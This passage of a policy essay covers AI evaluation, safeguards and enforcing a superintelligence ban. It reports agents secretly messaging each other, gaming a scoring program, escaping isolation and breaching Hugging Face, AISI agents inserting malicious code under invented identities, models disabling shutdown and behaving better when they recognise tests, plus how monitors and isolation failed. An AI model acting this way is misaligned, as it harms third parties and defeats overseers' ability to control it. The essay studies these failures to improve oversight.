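Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. It let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including an analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

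Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason has some merit, since spreading methods for faster AI research would increase the danger that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

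Anthropic clearly did not use its rights to suppress bad news. It allowed METR to publish that the company was speeding up, even though it was about to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But the public lost the means to judge whether METR was right. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts would normally help settle such a question, but they have not seen the evidence.

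Redaction on this scale is avoidable. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions except those noted in the report. This may be because evidence about how a model behaves is less useful to competitors than evidence about how to build a better one.

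Where secrecy is justified, a second evaluator could still read the full version and repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality rules, or officials could receive the evidence without publishing it. thezvi wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long, and to subpoena Anthropic. Illinois law gives officials only a redacted copy.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

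An embedded evaluator can watch a company make decisions rather than reconstruct them afterwards. Anthropic announced its first such partnership, with Accenture, on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators. Faculty, Warner's company, would lead the work. Its staff would try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for such work.

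CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. McCandlish said this arrangement was separate from the review published in November, which had begun earlier.

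Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Top-tier evaluators get nearly the same access as employees. In October only METR had this access, although Anthropic had announced Accenture's role as an embedded evaluator before METR's.

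Anthropic compared its plan to placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but those inspectors work for an authority that can give orders.

| | Who pays? | Who may publish? | Who can stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced the partnership | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, though Anthropic provides equipment and office space | METR, with limited redactions | Anthropic |
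| Auditor of an American public company | The company | The company, which must file the auditor's opinion | Regulators and stock exchanges, if the company has no proper audit |
| Examiner of an American national bank | The regulator, from fees it charges banks | Almost nobody, since examination reports are confidential | The regulator |

#### Who pays

Financial auditing shows how payment can corrupt an examination. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and both firms collapsed soon afterwards. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect the auditors. The audited company still pays, but its independent directors now choose the auditor instead of its management.

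American rules for financial auditors forbid close business relationships with the companies they audit. Accenture would have difficulty meeting a standard like this for AI evaluators. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, along with a consulting practice built around Claude and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, said in a public letter that organisations supplying embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies.

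Payment for the evaluations is probably a smaller problem than the consulting business Accenture is building around Claude. If Anthropic paid Accenture the whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that, but it might be much less willing to lose the consulting business. Warner welcomed the partnership as "joining forces with Anthropic". That may be only press-release language, but a financial auditor would avoid it.

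METR is in a better position because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though it does accept free use of the companies' models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field is small and many of the people who understand these systems have worked together. Adding a second evaluator with different personal ties and funders would be a better remedy than excluding experts with such ties.

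*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment combined several reforms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment, and measuring smoke is easier than assessing a frontier model. But a company's power over its auditor is likely to matter even more when the audit depends on judgment.

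In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic agrees that "funding should come from pooled or government sources" in the long run, but says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

#### Who may publish

METR has better terms as an embedded evaluator than it had for its autumn review. It can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. How much this helps depends on how Anthropic interprets those categories, since some of what it cut from the November report might count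 as model architecture.

Freedom to publish is also of little use to evaluators who don't have time to investigate. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right that six people will miss things. The problems they find are still real, but if their report mentions no problem in some area, that may be only because nobody looked there.

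#### Who may stop a release

Neither Accenture nor METR can stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Anthropic said in September that it would keep training and releasing frontier models while it worked with evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. An evaluator who found a serious danger the day before a launch could warn the staff and, if they ignored the warning, tell the public, which might embarrass Anthropic into waiting. Anthropic also let the evaluators in voluntarily, and a less cooperative company could ask them to leave.

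Financial auditors cannot shut down a company either, but a public company needs their opinion to meet its legal duties, so a refusal to sign has consequences. Legislators could give AI auditors similar influence by prohibiting the release of a frontier model until an accredited auditor had reported on it and officials had used the report to decide whether to allow the release. This would be better than giving the auditor a veto, because a company that loses billions of dollars when an auditor objects has a strong reason to look for a more agreeable one.

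### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that auditors run a model n times and it never does anything dangerous. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the failure rate may be as high as 0.1%, which could mean 1,000 failures if people then use the model a million times. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot establish that. If the rate were one in 10,000, auditors would have about a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs, and users would encounter about 100 failures in a million uses.

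Auditors would need about three million runs without a failure to support a claim that a system fails no more than once in a million runs. At $10 each, these runs would cost $30 million. Aviation's guideline of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would require three billion hours without one if engineers relied on testing alone. Engineers can calculate much of the risk instead, but AI auditors have to rely mostly on testing, which is least informative about very rare failures.

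The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Criminals keep trying requests until one works and then repeat it, so a weakness that turns up once in a million ordinary conversations might turn up every time for someone who has found it. Auditors deal with this by attacking the model themselves, but they have less time than all the world's criminals combined. The test runs may not be independent either, because 1,000 copies of one model that face the same situation may all make the same mistake.

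A single clear failure can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous, whereas thousands of clean runs prove only that the behaviour is not very common in the test. Testing therefore gives a regulator much better grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one. How much this matters depends on the harm a failure could do, since a failure rate of 0.1% is tolerable in a program that recommends films but not in one that could permanently escape human control.

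### Models that recognise tests

Clean results are even weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations during one automated audit. Both figures are for models that are now more than a year old. The 13% figure probably also underestimates how often the model recognised a test, since it may not always have said so.

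A model's ability to recognise tests can distort an audit's results, though recognition alone isn't evidence of deception, because the model may still behave as it would anywhere else. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises, auditors would see about 3 failures in 3,000 runs instead of 30, and would put the failure rate at 0.1%. If it recognised every test, they would never see a failure. Their upper bound on the failure rate, 3/n for n runs, would approach zero as they ran more tests, while the real rate stayed at 1%.

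A model's awareness that it is being tested may already affect research on deception. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments suggested that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

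Auditors can make their tests more realistic, but developers keep making models that are better at distinguishing tests from real use. Access to a model's reasoning helps, as it did with GPT-5, but only if the model writes down what it is really doing. Embedded evaluators can also study records of the work a company's models do for it every day. This largely avoids the problem of artificial tests because the records show how a model behaves in ordinary use. But they cover only situations that have already arisen. They cannot show what a model would do with a real opportunity to escape human control, and nobody wants to create that opportunity as a test.

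## Can safety be built in?

Auditors look for dangerous behaviour in existing systems. Warner also wanted developers to build in more technology to prevent it, though he didn't say which kinds. Developers already train models to respect limits. They also filter requests and answers, isolate models during tests and keep ways to shut them down. Some researchers doubt that these measures will be enough for systems smarter than people, and are working on designs that would be safe from the start.

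### Trained limits and filters

To make a model refuse dangerous requests, developers show it examples of good refusals and reward answers that people or other models judge acceptable. This makes refusals likely but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of this training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try the same thing, so trained refusals offer little protection once a developer has published the weights.

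Developers also train AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, to stay within their task and respect other people's property. This is harder to teach than refusing a request, because an agent that works for days will encounter situations its training didn't cover.

A filter is a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers, so it can work even when the model fails to refuse. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Of 10,000 attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. With the filters, the system blocked only slightly more ordinary requests and cost about 24% more to run. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and four of 339 participants got through all eight stages. Filters can therefore make misuse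 much harder, but they don't guarantee that it won't happen.

### Off-switches

In his lecture, Warner mentioned one remedy for a system that resists its off-switch, which is to keep it uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose that a machine is considering an action worth U to its owner, but it doesn't know U. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[U], and if it switches itself off, the value is zero. It can also propose the action and let the owner switch it off if U is negative. The value of waiting is then

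E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If U has a 70% chance of being +10 and a 30% chance of being −10, acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 7, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. But the advantage disappears if the machine is certain about U, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. Developers also don't know how to give a frontier model exactly this kind of uncertainty.

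Actual models have sometimes interfered with off-switches. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish, even when told not to. In some versions of the test, a model did so in up to 97% of runs. The models are now more than a year old and the situation was artificial, but the experiment is a good reason to put an off-switch where the model can't reach it, though somebody also has to know when to use it.

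### The Hugging Face incident

Isolation is meant to confine a model's actions to the computers on which a developer tests it, however the model behaves. It failed at OpenAI in July 2026, along with several other safeguards.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and agents stuck on these did most of the damage. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time.

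OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But the agents could all reach a shared service for downloading software, and some found a way to leave messages for each other there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

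Within hours the agents could produce flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it or alter the records of what they had done, though neither was needed to cheat. Some got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in the download service and looked for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined an attack that broke into the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

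Some agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another paused after writing that the attack was unauthorised, but went ahead when another agent told it to. So training had taught some agents to recognise the limit but did not reliably stop them from crossing it. OpenAI also found that the research model's training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, so part of the training may have made the problem worse.

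Isolation failed although OpenAI had tested it. The company had also run the models without the filters and instructions that protect its customers, and without its monitors for dangerous reasoning, because it wanted to find out what the models could do. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the staff who dealt with a security problem in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the download service, which happened to erase the board, and the agents had a new board the same day. An alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

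OpenAI says its usual safeguards would have made a great difference. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The company also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

That is the most encouraging result to come out of the incident, but it calls for caution because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the same attack, and Greenblatt notes that the independent investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards. Even if a hundredfold reduction had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, one of them might still have found a way in, and in July hundreds of agents quickly adopted a method that one agent had found.

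Developers can reduce the risk by combining safeguards. If isolation, filters and monitors each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one attack in a thousand. But suppose that in 5% of attacks a single cause defeats all of them, such as a decision to relax the safeguards for a test. The failure rate is then 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. Adding a fourth safeguard would hardly help if the same cause also defeated it.

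### Similar incidents elsewhere

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

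Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures aren't reliable rates of misbehaviour, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. As in the OpenAI tests, the evaluators had turned off the developers' filters. But no agent escaped from isolation, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

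Human review was one safeguard that worked. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of its own alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that several cases had been close and had depended on people being vigilant. Seven months earlier, AISI had reported that no model in its tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

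Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament on 7 September that in the summer's incidents, people had set each agent's task but the agent alone had decided how to carry it out (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He also cited AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, their length would grow more than fivefold in a year.

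Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reported that in October the AI minister told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Following that advice would not have prevented either July incident, and nor would a release licence, because both happened during tests. The chief technology officer of the NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, had asked for more, saying that developers need strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, and that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

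The Indian Express reported that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its hacking tests for similar behaviour and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. That is about one test in 47,000, so a few thousand tests could miss the behaviour. By October OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, and Meta and Google had each disclosed an escape from a test environment.

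### Designs meant to be safe from the start

The safeguards described so far are additions to models whose workings nobody fully understands. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has these parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world outside it.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
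3. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantified bound, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

In a water company, for example, the world model might describe pipes, pumps and demand, and the specification might require the pressure to stay within certain limits. A computer would check each of the AI's plans and reject any that it couldn't prove safe. The people checking the proof would not have to understand how the AI produced the plan, which is a great advantage if the AI is cleverer than they are.

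This is close to the mathematical guarantee that Warner wanted before anyone entered the red region of his map. But it holds only if the world model is right, which is hard to ensure. Engineers can describe a water network fairly well, but nobody can write down how every message an AI sends might affect the people who read it. The specification would also have to include the unwritten common sense that Warner's coffee robot lacked.

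Researchers have made more progress on the proofs than on the world models. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that the core of a small operating system, seL4, met its specification. The proof took years of expert work and covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code. By July 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, could write computer-checked proofs for five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs that take less expert work could soon make isolation more reliable, since a proof about a test computer's software needs a model of the computer, not of society. But the proof would hold only if its assumptions about the hardware and how staff had connected it were true.

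Bengio and colleagues suggested another design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit.

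The main attraction is that a system with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off. But someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer and repeat, making the predictor part of an agent. If the predictor served as a guardrail, an error in its estimates could allow a disaster. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. None of the leading models of 2026 uses either design, so the designs are a better reason to fund research than to approve a system now.

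### A small safety case

A developer that wants permission to proceed has to organize its evidence into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for this. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues listed several ways to make one for AI. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that other measures would stop it, that it would behave well even if nothing stopped it, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe.

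Suppose a developer wants to spend a month testing how well a new model can hack. The developer's main claim is that the model will not damage any computer outside the test. The evidence below is invented, but a careful company could collect evidence like it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot leave the test computers | Expert hackers spent a month trying to get out and failed | The model may find a flaw that they missed |
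| A monitor will notice if it starts to leave | The monitor caught 98 of 100 staged escapes | A real escape may not resemble the staged ones |
| Staff will stop it before it does harm | In drills, staff stopped every run within 30 minutes | The model may need less than 30 minutes |
| It will seldom try to leave | It made no attempt in 3,000 practice runs | It may have recognised the practice runs as tests |

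This is a good case if the model is much worse at hacking than the experts. If better hackers spent a month looking for a way out and found none, the model probably won't find one, and the other sub-claims provide some protection if it does.

If the model hacks better than the experts, their failure is no longer good evidence that it will fail too. The first sub-claim depends on a premise the developer did not state, that the testers would find any flaw the model could find. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that the company's own tests had missed. The second sub-claim has the same problem, because the experts could stage only the kinds of escape they had thought of.

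The developer could use an AI as capable as the new model to look for flaws, but it would need a reason to trust that AI, which would require another safety case. The developer could also physically disconnect the test computers from every network. That would be much stronger evidence for a hacking test, although the model might still persuade an employee to take something out. And the developer can't keep a useful product disconnected forever.

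OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends the idea of a safety case to training, an earlier stage of development. Training is a sensible stage to cover, since OpenAI's agents had begun using unauthorised message boards during training in May. But a safety case for training also has to predict abilities the model doesn't have yet, which makes the missing premise even harder to support.

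### Safeguards as a condition of permission

People who would permit the most powerful systems only with safeguards can point out that most of the failures in July were avoidable. OpenAI had effective monitors but didn't run them on these tests. It now requires them for all training and tests in which its strongest models use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could make these rules conditions of permission and check the records, which is much easier than checking whether a model is trustworthy.

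Some developers accept the principle. Amodei wants authorities to be able to refuse permission for a model whose safeguards have not kept pace. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that would depend on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). TechRadar reported that Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta wants the British government to consider including "kill switches" in its cyber security bill. Okta could profit from such rules.

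Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban, think no present method would be enough. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems through training and do not design their inner workings, so nobody can be sure what a system will pursue once it has new options. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods would then have to work the first time on a system that could. AISI gave a related warning in a letter that Burnham read out to MPs, saying that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reported.

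The July incident supports part of each view. OpenAI eventually found its agents, stopped them and changed its rules, so developers can still correct some serious failures. But it discovered the attack only after it happened. These agents were trying to pass a test, and agents trying to stay hidden might have been much harder to find.

Safeguards are a reasonable condition for allowing AI systems whose failures people can still detect and reverse. They would have to apply during training and internal tests, and a developer that switched off a filter for an evaluation would need to isolate the model more strictly to compensate. The conditions would also need frequent review, because a safety case that was sound for one model may fail for a model released six months later that is better at hacking. A regulator could set the same conditions for a superintelligence, but no developer can currently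 show that the safeguards would hold.

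## Could a ban be enforced?

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, officials would need to detect a forbidden project while it was under way, first in their own country and then in countries that might not want to stop.

### What officials could watch at home

An American ban would mostly affect a few well-known companies, and officials could send inspectors to their data centres. A company that trained a forbidden system in secret would be harder to find, but it would still need chips, a building, electricity and skilled staff.

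*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the fullest account of how to find them. It is a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Chips are the best starting point because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Officials could compare these companies' sales records with the chips that owners declare. Smuggling makes the records less reliable. MIRI's researchers think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into China.

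Satellites can spot a data centre with more than about 10,000 H100s by its size, electrical substation and heat. Officials could also look for unexplained electricity use. The largest data centres draw as much power as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors might visit smelters to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

Staff may be the best source of information about anything smaller. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors, and the paper on DeepSeek-V3 had 199 authors. A secret project could manage with fewer people, but any of them might report it, especially if they feared what they were building.

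### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Developers get roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from an H100 chip. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Dividing a compute threshold by that number gives the number of chips needed to reach the threshold in a 100-day training run. The table also shows the chips' cost at 2025 prices and the electricity they would use, at 700 watts each and excluding cooling.

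| Training compute | Chips for 100 days | Chips for a year | Power for the 100-day run | Cost of chips for the 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 80 | 0.2 megawatts | $9 million |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 790 | 2 megawatts | $90 million |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 7,900 | 20 megawatts | $900 million |

The MIRI draft says that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy to find. It describes the difficulty at 1,000 chips as uncertain and says the search may become quite difficult below 100. A threshold of 10²⁶ is therefore easy to police, unlike one of 10²⁴, and the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10²⁵ is in between. A government with search warrants and sales records would probably find 2,900 chips on its own territory, but a foreign intelligence service might miss them.

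These numbers are somewhat optimistic. A developer who trained for a year would need only about a quarter of the chips. The draft also assumes that developers use less precise arithmetic and get about 10¹⁵ operations a second from each chip, which would reduce the number of chips needed for 10²⁵ operations in 100 days to about 1,200. A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies under different names, so officials would need those companies' customer records too.

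High compute thresholds are the easiest to police, but they are also the easiest for developers to stay under. DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of 10²⁵ operations, so a ban at 10²⁶ would not have covered it. As researchers learn to do more with less compute, a government that lowers the threshold to keep up will have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

### What the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to work out whether it is training new models, because most proposals would let people keep using existing ones. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data with each other than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between the chips, which would make large-scale training impractical but still let people run existing models.

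This works less well for newer methods. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer rewards the good ones, so inference makes up much of the work. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to improve a 32-billion-parameter model on computers around the world. That model was small, but the method doesn't need fast cables between sites.

Inference can also be dangerous in itself if the models are doing AI research. The MIRI researchers considered this a minor problem in August 2025, because it wasn't obvious that the models of the time could speed up progress toward superintelligence very much. METR's autumn 2026 review of Anthropic casts doubt on that assumption. To enforce a ban on recursive self-improvement, inspectors would have to know what work the models were doing. They could learn this through embedded evaluators, but not from satellites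 or electricity meters.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models complicate enforcement because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model, but one server with eight of them can run it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many. The MIRI draft concedes that governments could not feasibly stop people from using these models.

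Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated the gap at "months". So if legislators wait until a closed model shows a dangerous ability, they may have only a few months before somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, and few legislatures pass a major law that quickly.

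A ban on publishing new weights would help if it came early enough, but an American ban would not bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models. Those companies might slow down if American ones stopped, because they would have no newer models to learn from, but they would probably still reach the level where the Americans stopped.

### Would a national ban hand the lead to China?

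Even supporters of a worldwide ban accept that an American ban alone would not be a safeguard for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On this view, if only the United States banned superintelligence, another country would still build it.

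The argument is strong, but a country that could catch up with a paused leader in six months might still need much longer to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much further there is to go. China also has fewer good chips. Bessent himself thought it was "probably many years behind" in making them, and on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The United States could keep these controls during a pause, though smuggling would weaken them.

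Building superintelligence first matters only if the winner can control it. Someone who thinks control is likely has good reason to want a democracy to get there first. But if a superintelligence would escape any developer's control, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, an American one would be no safer for Americans than a Chinese one. Disagreements about China therefore often come from disagreements about whether anyone could control the system.

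Supporters reply that a national ban is a step toward an agreement. China has little reason to stop while American companies race ahead, and an American law would show that the United States was willing to accept the limits it wanted from others. But once the United States had stopped, China could benefit without offering anything in return. Congress could avoid this by passing a ban that took effect only when China accepted matching limits. This would preserve the United States' bargaining power, but the race would continue during the negotiations.

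### The MIRI treaty

Campaigners have been drafting such an agreement for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft of November 2025 is much more detailed. In a shorter version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues say it describes what the prohibition demanded by the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice.

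The treaty would ban all new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first examine the code and data. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely. For existing models, the treaty would ban further training above 10²³ operations. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

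Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It would update its list of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

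The 16-chip limit leaves a gap. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so few people would try to train a new model that way. But they would reach 10²³, the limit for retraining an existing model, in about 73 days. Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore break that limit, perhaps starting from a powerful open-weight model. According to the draft, the maximum might have to come down to eight chips, but that would only double the time and would be even harder to police.

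The treaty would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea", but they argue that a limit on compute would soon fail without it. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a dangerous 100-day run that takes 290 chips now would take about 11 in three years, too few for the treaty to monitor. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and join the staff of some organisations. They estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make monitoring known experts feasible, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. This part of the plan would severely restrict what scientists may study, teach and publish, and it would probably be the hardest for a free society to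 accept.

#### Inspections and cheating

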